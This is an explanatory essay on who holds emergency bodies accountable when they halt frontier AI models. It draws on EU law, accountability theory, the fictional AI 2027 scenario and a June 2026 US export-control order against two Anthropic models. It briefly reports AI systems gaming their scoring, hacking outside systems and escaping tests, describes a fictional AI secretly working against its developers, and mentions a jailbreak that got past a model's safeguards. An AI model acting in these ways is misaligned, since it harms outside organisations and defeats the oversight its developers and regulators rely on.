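# Who an emergency body answers to when it decides the fate of an AI system

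## The decisions, and the bodies that can make them

An emergency body is any official or council that can act against a serious danger at once, before going through the usual procedure. Examples include health ministers who close schools in an epidemic and aviation authorities that ground an aircraft type after a crash. Emergency action extended to AI in June 2026, when a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models offline. An official order that blocks, restricts, suspends or shuts down an AI model is called a halt order. The European Union has had a standing power to issue such orders since August 2026, and members of the US Congress have proposed another.

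The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. That level rises every few months, so lawmakers define these models by something they can measure. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that Congress has not passed, uses dollar thresholds. It would apply to systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, and only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Companies borrow such legal definitions for their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers whatever counts as a frontier model under California law or as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" under EU law.

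A frontier model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, computers run the model on text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its output. The developer then stores the weights as files. When someone sends the model a question, servers use the weights to calculate an answer, a step called inference. Stopping inference leaves the files intact, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can start the model again. The files are also easy to copy, so a government that makes a company switch off its servers does not stop others from running copies they have downloaded or stolen.

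### From delay to deletion

The mildest decision is to delay a release. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the US government's request. The company complied under protest, and the model was out by mid-July. A delay ends by itself, but the developer can't recover the lost time, and a few weeks can matter when rivals keep releasing new models.

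An official can also limit who may use a model, or for what. The Kill Switch bill lists several such measures, including slowing the service down and disabling a single capability. A limit can become a suspension, in which a model is unavailable to all its users but everyone expects it to return. The June order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July.

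A shutdown carries no such expectation, but it can be reversed as long as someone keeps the weights. The Kill Switch bill would require a company under an order to preserve both the weights and the telemetry (the technical records of the model's operation).

An order can also come earlier and forbid a training run. California's legislature came close to this in 2024 by passing S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to halt a training run as well as the finished model and its derivatives, but the governor vetoed it. Companies sometimes stop their own runs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. In principle, a ban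 on training is as reversible as a delay, since the company can train later. But nobody can inspect a model that a ban prevented, so neither officials nor their critics can prove how dangerous it would have been.

Deleting the weights is the only decision that cannot be reversed. The developer could train a successor, at great expense, but it would be a different model. Deletion also destroys the best evidence of whether the model was as dangerous as the officials believed, so a court could not test it afterwards. If a copy survives elsewhere, deletion does not remove the danger either.

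Restarting a model does not necessarily undo the consequences of an order to halt it. Many frontier models now work as agents, using tools to send messages, place orders and change databases. Perez points out that halting an agent does not reverse what it has already done outside its own system. Halting can also damage services that depend on the model, and the failures may be permanent even if the suspension lasts only two days. For that reason, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

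### Who could give the order

A national executive can often stop a model without an AI law. The June order was an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department, which cited national-security authorities. According to Perez, an executive order on AI that the president had signed a week earlier provided no basis for the directive. That executive order's section on frontier models states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Heads of government commonly make such decisions with advice from a national security council, a committee of ministers and security officials that serves one government. These councils are distinct from the UN Security Council, a body of 15 member states whose decisions bind all UN members.

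Some countries have given regulators the power by statute. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnamese agencies may require the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident. Chinese regulators may order a generative AI service to suspend if its provider refuses to correct a violation. The United States has only proposals. The Kill Switch bill would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026) lists others, including one that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safeguards. Democrats will control the next Congress while a Republican holds the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's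 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), this division leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the clearest standing power over frontier models themselves. Under the official text of *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Perez explains that this power is stronger than it sounds, because a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

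The Commission prefers to resolve matters before that stage. Its AI Office, which supervises model providers, calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" in guidance from the European Commission. If a provider offers commitments in a later, structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* likens this to EU competition law, where a company can settle a case without a formal finding against it. Settlements are quick, but they leave outsiders with less to examine than a reasoned order would.

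The European Commission has escalated its enforcement since its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Two weeks later a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses a possible gap in the law that the case exposed. Article 93 concerns a model's availability on the market, and it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

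The UN Security Council has so far dealt with AI by holding meetings. The first, on AI's risks in general, took place in 2023, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, took place on 23 September 2026. France argued there that such models make dangerous expertise in cyberattack, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would make them a matter for the Council. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). His objection matters because the United States is one of five states that can veto a substantive decision. Any Council decision would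 also bind governments rather than companies, so a government would still have to make the company comply.

States could instead create a new body by treaty. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, and that governments should have treaty texts and shutdown protocols ready for that moment. They also want national crisis powers with triggers fixed in advance, "subject to democratic accountability". They acknowledge that international institutions lack the means to enforce anything against the strongest states, and that China cannot accept inspections that would open confidential weights to third parties. The September meeting gave little reason for more optimism. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*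 (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulator, while China's ambassador called for emergency response mechanisms.

That leaves the companies, which can act on their systems directly and sometimes do so without telling anyone. Anthropic rolled back part of a model's training in February 2026, after finding that the model was gaming its scoring, and in April it froze some of its training environments. It disclosed neither step until August, Perez notes. The written policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying or withholding a model, but not stopping one already in use. US policy nonetheless relies on the companies. An accord that their chief executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But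 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", Arab News reported.

### What the existing rules leave open

Perez reviewed forty instruments written mainly to govern AI, including statutes, executive measures, international declarations, technical standards and company policies, and found seven with binding provisions on halting AI systems. A provision counted as binding if it gave an authority the power to order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in the capacity to stop. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

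Only three of the seven laws (the EU's, Vietnam's and the older Korean act) provide for intervening in a system while it is running. The EU's law requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but the business that uses the system and the person it assigns to oversee it control the button, and no public authority may press it.

Thirteen of the forty instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing much the same problem. Counting them as one raises the share of instruments with a binding stop from under a fifth to a quarter. More importantly, the survey leaves out general laws, and the June order was made under one of those. Governments may therefore be able to halt a frontier model despite the scarcity that Perez found, but a government in a hurry may well do so under a statute that nobody drafted with AI in mind, and whose safeguards, if it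 has any, were meant for other cases.

Perez found that none of the seven instruments fully sets out how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when operation may resume. Coordination is hard because an agent has no single off switch. Perez counts six places where someone can interrupt it: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. Instructions the model has already issued may still go through after it is stopped, and a program that loses one tool may find another. No instrument provides for action at several of these places at once.

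The closest thing to a rule on preservation is a Chinese requirement that providers of humanlike chatbots store the relevant records when they stop a service over a major security threat. No instrument specifies who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence, so Anthropic and the US government had to work that out for themselves in June.

A company under a halt order may therefore not know whom it has to convince, or of what. Outsiders are in an even worse position, because under almost all of these instruments the information used to justify a stop would come from the company that built the model. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He was talking about the companies that build AI, but the power to switch off a model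 that hospitals and banks rely on is also large. A cabinet secretary or a chief executive could use it in an afternoon, on evidence that very few people have seen, which raises the question of who can hold these bodies to account when they act.

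## What it takes for a body to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Politicians call almost any institution they approve of accountable, so the word is useful only if some institutions fail to meet its definition. Bovens proposed his definition for the European Union, whose critics complained of accountability deficits but had no systematic way to show that one existed.

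The word "accountable" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made landholders give a count of what they possessed. Today, citizens demand accounts from those who govern them.

### The parts of the definition

The actor is the person or organisation that must explain the decision. With a halt order, the actor can be hard to identify because a company's engineers supply test results, an agency interprets them, advisers recommend a measure and a minister signs it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the whole organisation as the actor, blame whoever is at the top, hold any member liable for everything, or work out what each person contributed. He thinks holding any member liable for everything is fair only in special cases, such as a small cabinet. An emergency council of ten might qualify, although members who had voted against an order could reasonably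 object.

The forum is whoever receives the explanation, for example a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The general public may not count, because it is not a definite body that an actor can report to and argue with. Most public bodies answer to several forums, which judge them by different standards. A court may find a halt order lawful while legislators think it unwise and engineers think it pointless.

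The duty to explain may come from statute or custom, but the actor must feel bound by it. An emergency body that can choose when to explain itself can stop as soon as the questions become awkward. The body must also give reasons. Users who read a notice that a model is unavailable on national-security grounds learn what happened, but not why it was justified.

Next, the forum must be able to ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was proper. This matters a great deal for halt orders, because the first account will usually rest on evidence that only the body and the developer have seen. The forum then reaches a judgment, which may well be favourable.

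Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the actor must at least risk consequences, because otherwise it is only providing information. The consequences can be informal. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, had to appear before courts, but the publicity alone did great damage to her career. The forum also does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but can report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. The forum may also block or amend the decision. This matters most to people who depend on a halted model, because dismissing the official who signed the order does not restore the model.

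### Transparency, responsibility, control and legitimacy

If the European Commission published every halt order with full reasons, it would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if a specific institution had the job of examining those reasons and could act on what it found. Conversely, a parliamentary committee that questions officials behind closed doors can hold them to account while the public learns very little.

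Responsibility, in the everyday sense, is a quality of the person or organization that acts. Anthropic may have behaved responsibly when it rolled back part of a model's training, but outsiders had no reason to ask whether it had done enough until it disclosed the rollback.

Control is broader than accountability. A president who tells a minister in advance never to halt a model that hospitals use is controlling the minister, but the minister has not had to explain a decision to anyone. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish the two by timing. They class the US president's veto as a check, because it stops an action from going ahead, and impeachment as accountability, because it follows the conduct. Bovens is less strict and counts a forum's power to veto the actor's decisions among the possible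 consequences of being held to account. For halt orders, it seems more useful to look at whether the body has to give its reasons. A judge who hears the evidence and lifts an order is holding the body to account, while a second official who must co-sign every order may do so without asking for reasons.

Legitimacy is the acceptance that a body has the right to act as it does. Accountability can strengthen legitimacy, but a body can have one without the other. An independent commission judged NATO's 1999 war against Serbia legitimate because its purpose was to protect an innocent population, even though the war was technically illegal under the UN Charter. That judgment left open whether anyone could hold the NATO governments accountable for how they fought.

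### Who is entitled to an explanation

A democracy's constitution largely settles who may hold officials to account, but nothing comparable settles this between states. Grant and Keohane trace much of the argument about unaccountable international bodies to two competing ideas of who should hold those bodies to account.

Power-holders answer to those who gave them their power under the delegation model, and to those affected by their decisions under the participation model. The World Bank looks accountable under the delegation model, because its staff answer to the governments that created and fund it, but unaccountable under the participation model, because poor people living with its projects have little say. Similarly, if the US government halts an AI system that a hospital in Nairobi relies on, the hospital has a claim under the participation model but not under the delegation model,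 since Kenyans never gave the US government any power.

The delegation and participation models each have a strict and a loose version. In strict delegation, an official is an agent who should do what the principal wants. In loose delegation, the official is a trustee who uses discretion within the duties of the office. In strict participation, the people affected give instructions. In the loose version, a leader acts and they approve or reject the results. Emergency bodies are nearly always trustees, because nobody can write detailed instructions for a danger that has not yet appeared. Trustees may defend an unpopular order by showing that they had the authority to issue it and that it served the purpose of that authority. The second is hard to show when the purpose was to prevent something.

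Domestic elections satisfy both models because voters give a government its power and are also subject to it, but no election does this for the world. Without a defined public, the participation model also has trouble settling who is entitled to take part. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected by a decision were enough, everyone who buys gasoline could claim a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation.

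They therefore look for mechanisms that work without a world electorate. Keohane, in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), had identified eight. The joint article drops elections and keeps seven:

| Mechanism | Who holds the power-holder to account | What the power-holder can lose | A case from security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Career prospects, pay, freedom to act | The UN Secretary-General's authority over UN officials |
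| Supervisory | Another organisation, or a group of states | Freedom to act, office | UN supervision in parts of the former Yugoslavia |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | States that withhold their UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Authority, or liberty after a criminal conviction | The Hague tribunal for the former Yugoslavia |
| Market | Investors and customers | Capital, sales | Foreign customers who leave an AI supplier that a government can switch off |
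| Peer | Comparable organisations or states | Cooperation | France, Germany and Russia opposing the US over Iraq in 2003 |
| Public reputation | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | The cost of acting alone to US "soft power", its ability to persuade |

The market case is hypothetical. Grant and Keohane's own example is investors refusing to lend to developing countries during a crisis. Market accountability would also be odd for a halt order, because customers would punish the company for something the government did.

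The first four mechanisms, which depend mainly on delegation, are the ones with firm sanctions. A very powerful state can escape most of them abroad because it doesn't need anyone's subsidy and can refuse to submit to an international court. Before the Iraq war, France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack, but the United States had ample resources and enough support at home to go ahead largely free of sanctions.

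Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states, contrary to what their critics usually assume. However, these organisations answer mainly to those states. An international AI council would probably face close supervision of its budget and staff, while a national government that halted a model used worldwide would answer chiefly to its own institutions. Companies raise a different problem because no public delegated to them the power to switch off their models. Their shareholders can remove managers but have little reason to object to a decision that profits the firm and harms outsiders.

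### When an order is followed by nothing

Suppose a council shuts down a model in March because its members believe criminals are about to use it against power grids. By December, no grid has failed. The order may have prevented an attack. Or perhaps the model could never have carried one out, the criminals lost interest, or the grids' ordinary defences would have held.

The quiet months cannot help anyone choose between these explanations, because the order stopped the model from running, which would have given evidence about whether the order was needed. Suppose that in March there was a 20 percent chance that the model was dangerous, and that a dangerous model left running had a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster by December. If the council had left it running and nothing had happened, the chance that it was dangerous would have fallen to about 11 percent (0.1 divided by 0.9). But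 if the order removed the danger completely, there would have been no disaster whether or not the model was dangerous, so the estimate stays at 20 percent.

A forum therefore could not judge the council by results. Bovens notes a distinction between accountability for a product and accountability for a procedure, and here the forum can still inspect the procedure. It can ask what the members knew in March, whether the warning came from someone with a commercial interest in stopping the model, and whether anyone outside the developer had repeated the tests. It can also check whether anybody presented the case against a halt, whether the minutes include it, and whether the council followed its own rules on quorum, voting and hearing the developer.

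Even the prediction can be partly tested if someone has kept the weights. Researchers can run the model in isolation and see whether it can find flaws in grid software, as the council feared. The test would show whether the model has that ability, but not whether criminals would have used it, and a model that can recognise a test might behave differently outside it. A forum with access to the weights can still rule out some bad justifications.

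Whether the order was proportionate can be judged separately from both. A council that feared one capability should be able to explain why it did not disable only that capability, or delay access for new users. It should have estimated the harm to hospitals and businesses that relied on the model, and it should have lifted the order when the grounds for it disappeared. Some of the harm from an order is visible afterwards, even though the benefit is not.

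This imbalance can distort decisions in either direction. If a council leaves a model running and disaster follows, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can prove that a halt was needless, so the council has a reason to halt. It also has a reason not to, because users who lose a service know who took it away, while people spared an attack don't know that they were. Grant and Keohane warn that fear of bad publicity can discourage bold action that would save lives. They suggest that the World Bank, after fierce criticism of its large dams, will be reluctant to build more even where a dam would do good. A forum that reviews procedure and ignores luck gives officials less reason to lean either way, provided it also examines their decisions not to act.

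### The committee in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote with colleagues in 2025, includes the opposite problem, a quiet period after a decision not to halt. In the story, researchers at OpenBrain, a leading American company, suspect in 2027 that their most advanced system, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas and the White House decides to increase its control over the company.

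In the scenario AI 2027, a contract amendment creates an Oversight Committee made up of OpenBrain's leadership and several government employees. Researchers brief the committee on why it should stop all internal use of Agent-4, while others argue that the case is unproven. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so two members changing their votes would turn one result into the other. Readers do not learn how each member voted.

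After the vote to continue in *AI 2027*, the public hears that OpenBrain is adding safety measures. The worried researchers have "no recourse" except to hope that the fixes work. Months later, the committee is easily persuaded to give a successor system more autonomy, partly because "nothing bad has happened since". In the arithmetic above, a quiet period with the model running was at least weak evidence of safety. Here it is almost no evidence, because a system waiting for a better moment to act would be quiet too.

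A forum for this committee is hard to find. Its government members have superiors in the executive branch, and its company executives presumably answer to their boards, but neither superior can call the committee as a whole to account. Congress can summon people, but Kokotajlo and Lifland, in a note on an earlier stage of the story, describe Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to intervene. In the slowdown ending, the committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, among them the president, so the officials' highest superior is then a fellow member.

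The press and the public have some influence, and public pressure is one reason for the vote to slow down. Later in that ending, the members give both major parties equal access to a superhuman AI for campaign advice before the 2028 election. *AI 2027* attributes this partly to idealism and partly to the threat of whistleblowing, since Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if they learned of unequal access. Bodies are often held accountable by the reactions they anticipate. But here that depends on an insider being willing to leak, and no outsider has a right to be told anything. The members can read logs of each other's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for them to plot against one another but gives outsiders no access. They wonder whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself but mostly avoid the question.

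The slowdown ending goes far better for humanity, but the committee is hardly more accountable in it. Its members make a better choice under the same arrangement. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not recommend that arrangement, and say they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending.

Real arrangements already differ from the fictional one. OpenAI has a four-person safety panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of a new system. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware had made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. The regulators can therefore hold OpenAI to its promise, but this does not by itself oblige the panel to justify each decision. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) goes further, proposing a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or reject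 key decisions. A legislature that grants a power by statute can require reports on its use and can take it back, whereas the parties to a contract can amend it between themselves, as the White House and OpenBrain did.

### A checklist

Four questions bring out most of the differences between these bodies, and they apply equally to a ministry, a court order or a UN resolution:

1. Who is the forum? It should be possible to name a person or institution outside the body that does not depend on the body for its position.
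2. What must the body tell it? A bare announcement is the minimum. A useful account includes the evidence, the milder measures that the body rejected and any dissenting votes.
3. When must it be told? An explanation that arrives after someone has deleted the weights, or after a temporary order has run out, may come too late to change anything.
4. What can the forum do? It may be able to reverse the order, cut the budget or remove members, or it may only be able to publish a critical report and hope that someone with more power reads it.

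## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to write a voluntary framework that would let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners.

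Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that what the government did ten days later starkly contradicted this clause. That is fair as political criticism, but the clause is narrower than it looks because section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. An official who found a licensing power in an older statute could use it without breaching the order.

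### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5, the public version, runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that could help a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

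Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, was stress-testing Fable 5 that week, and its researchers found a jailbreak, or a way past the model's safeguards, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026). The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak on Thursday, 11 June.

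At 1 pm on Friday the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", a company source says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models were still up at 5:21 pm, when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a license, "until further notice", before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't separate foreign users from the rest, it had cut off everyone's access to Fable by about 10 pm.

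The 90-minute deadline therefore came from a demand made by telephone, and it expired almost three hours before the order arrived. The order took effect immediately.

Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to its own foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable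 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and giving such approval before the public can use a product is very close to licensing it.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

Officials and people close to Anthropic gave Axios conflicting accounts of these events. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side in a public post. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares his account with the company's.

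| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic declined a request to delay its new models | The government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5 |
| Friday's talks | Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model | The government called at 1 pm with a deadline and gave no details of the threat |
| The jailbreak | It could make a cyber weapon operable, and Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model | It exposed minor flaws that other public models can find, and Anthropic did not refuse to resolve the issue |
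| Access from abroad | Anthropic had let an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party use Mythos | The case involved a global telecoms company, and Anthropic revoked the access without a threat of export controls |

Some of these statements can be reconciled. A company that spends a morning arguing that a problem is trivial may not think it has refused anything, while the officials hear a refusal. The disagreement about the release is harder to reconcile. A source close to Anthropic first told Axios only that the government had not objected, but two days later the company claimed explicit approval. A written record of the approval would settle the matter.

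Accounts of the reasons for the order also differed. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg also saw the letter and found no basis in it for why the restrictions were necessary, so Lutnick apparently named a danger without giving evidence for it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Other officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. That charge is strange because the order asked only for voluntary cooperation under a framework that the agencies had not yet written.

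The jailbreak and the suspected Chinese access support restrictions on different models. A way around Fable's safeguards is a reason to restrict Fable, but it has little bearing on Mythos 5, which the company had deliberately given fewer safeguards and fewer users. The suspicion about China is a reason to restrict Mythos, though the White House learned of the telecoms case before Mythos 5 came out. Lutnick put both models under one order without saying which concern applied to which model.

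Anthropic could at least test the claim about the jailbreak after the order, because it still had the model and the Amazon report. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Every model in the comparison could do that too. If these results are correct, keeping Fable from a Chinese intelligence service would not have denied the service this particular ability.

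Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at the company's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and the government has published no test of its own that contradicts the company's result. Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow question of what the jailbreak unlocked, but it is less clear whether officials could have known this by Friday afternoon.

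### How access became an export

The Commerce Department normally changes its export rules publicly, with time for comments. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and confidentially. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, it had never before enforced export controls over access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented because earlier letters dealt with specific customers, while this one covered every foreigner in the world.

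Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries. The regulation is a poor match for an order that also barred Canadians and Germans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the more basic question of whether using Fable involves an export at all. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

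The government could reply that a rival can ask a model many questions and train its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation, which Anthropic has often warned about. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally covered it.

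### OpenAI, the framework and the new task force

On 26 June, the day Lutnick loosened the controls on Mythos, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. OpenAI had not received an export-control letter. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, and treating the government's request as optional would have been reckless. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve, according to PYMNTS.

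The framework required by the executive order was supposed to make this more orderly. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A company invited to take part can presumably ask for the rules, but a hospital that depends on the company's model cannot.

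Much of the technical work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and is part of the Commerce Department, the department that issued the June order. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose alleged weakness was the reason given for the order. AP has reported a request that CAISI staff report to the White House. The people who test a model would then answer to the officials who want to halt it or to defend having halted it, which would make unwelcome findings harder to deliver.

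On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

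The force coordinates federal policy and is not a regulator. Its job is to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, and it has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks, the opportunities and the government's role. It will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Export control is one of those powers, so a recommendation to use it more often could take effect without a vote in Congress.

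### The case for acting as the administration did

On that Friday, officials had a warning from a company that knew the model well and calls from at least five other companies. Anthropic describes Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, anyone who learned of it over the weekend could have used it, and a process with hearings and comment periods would have finished long after the damage. An official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order was also reversible, and the department lifted it in less than three weeks.

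Secrecy also has a reasonable defence. A precise description of a jailbreak tells people how to use it, and a precise account of who in China had access to Mythos might reveal how American intelligence found out. But the government could keep these details from the public and still show them to judges. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 756.3 Judicial review of agency action* allows the government to show classified evidence to a court privately, without the other side present.

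Competition with China is a reason to regulate AI lightly in general but to intervene forcefully in rare cases. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). A licensing law would slow every release by every American developer, whereas an emergency letter burdens only the model that worries officials. One of those officials told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

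Finally, the president was elected, unlike Anthropic or Amazon. When a company and the government disagree about whether a product threatens national security, someone has to decide before the evidence is complete, and voters gave that job to the president. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block a frontier model that poses unacceptable risks, and the company repeated the principle in its statement on the night of the order.

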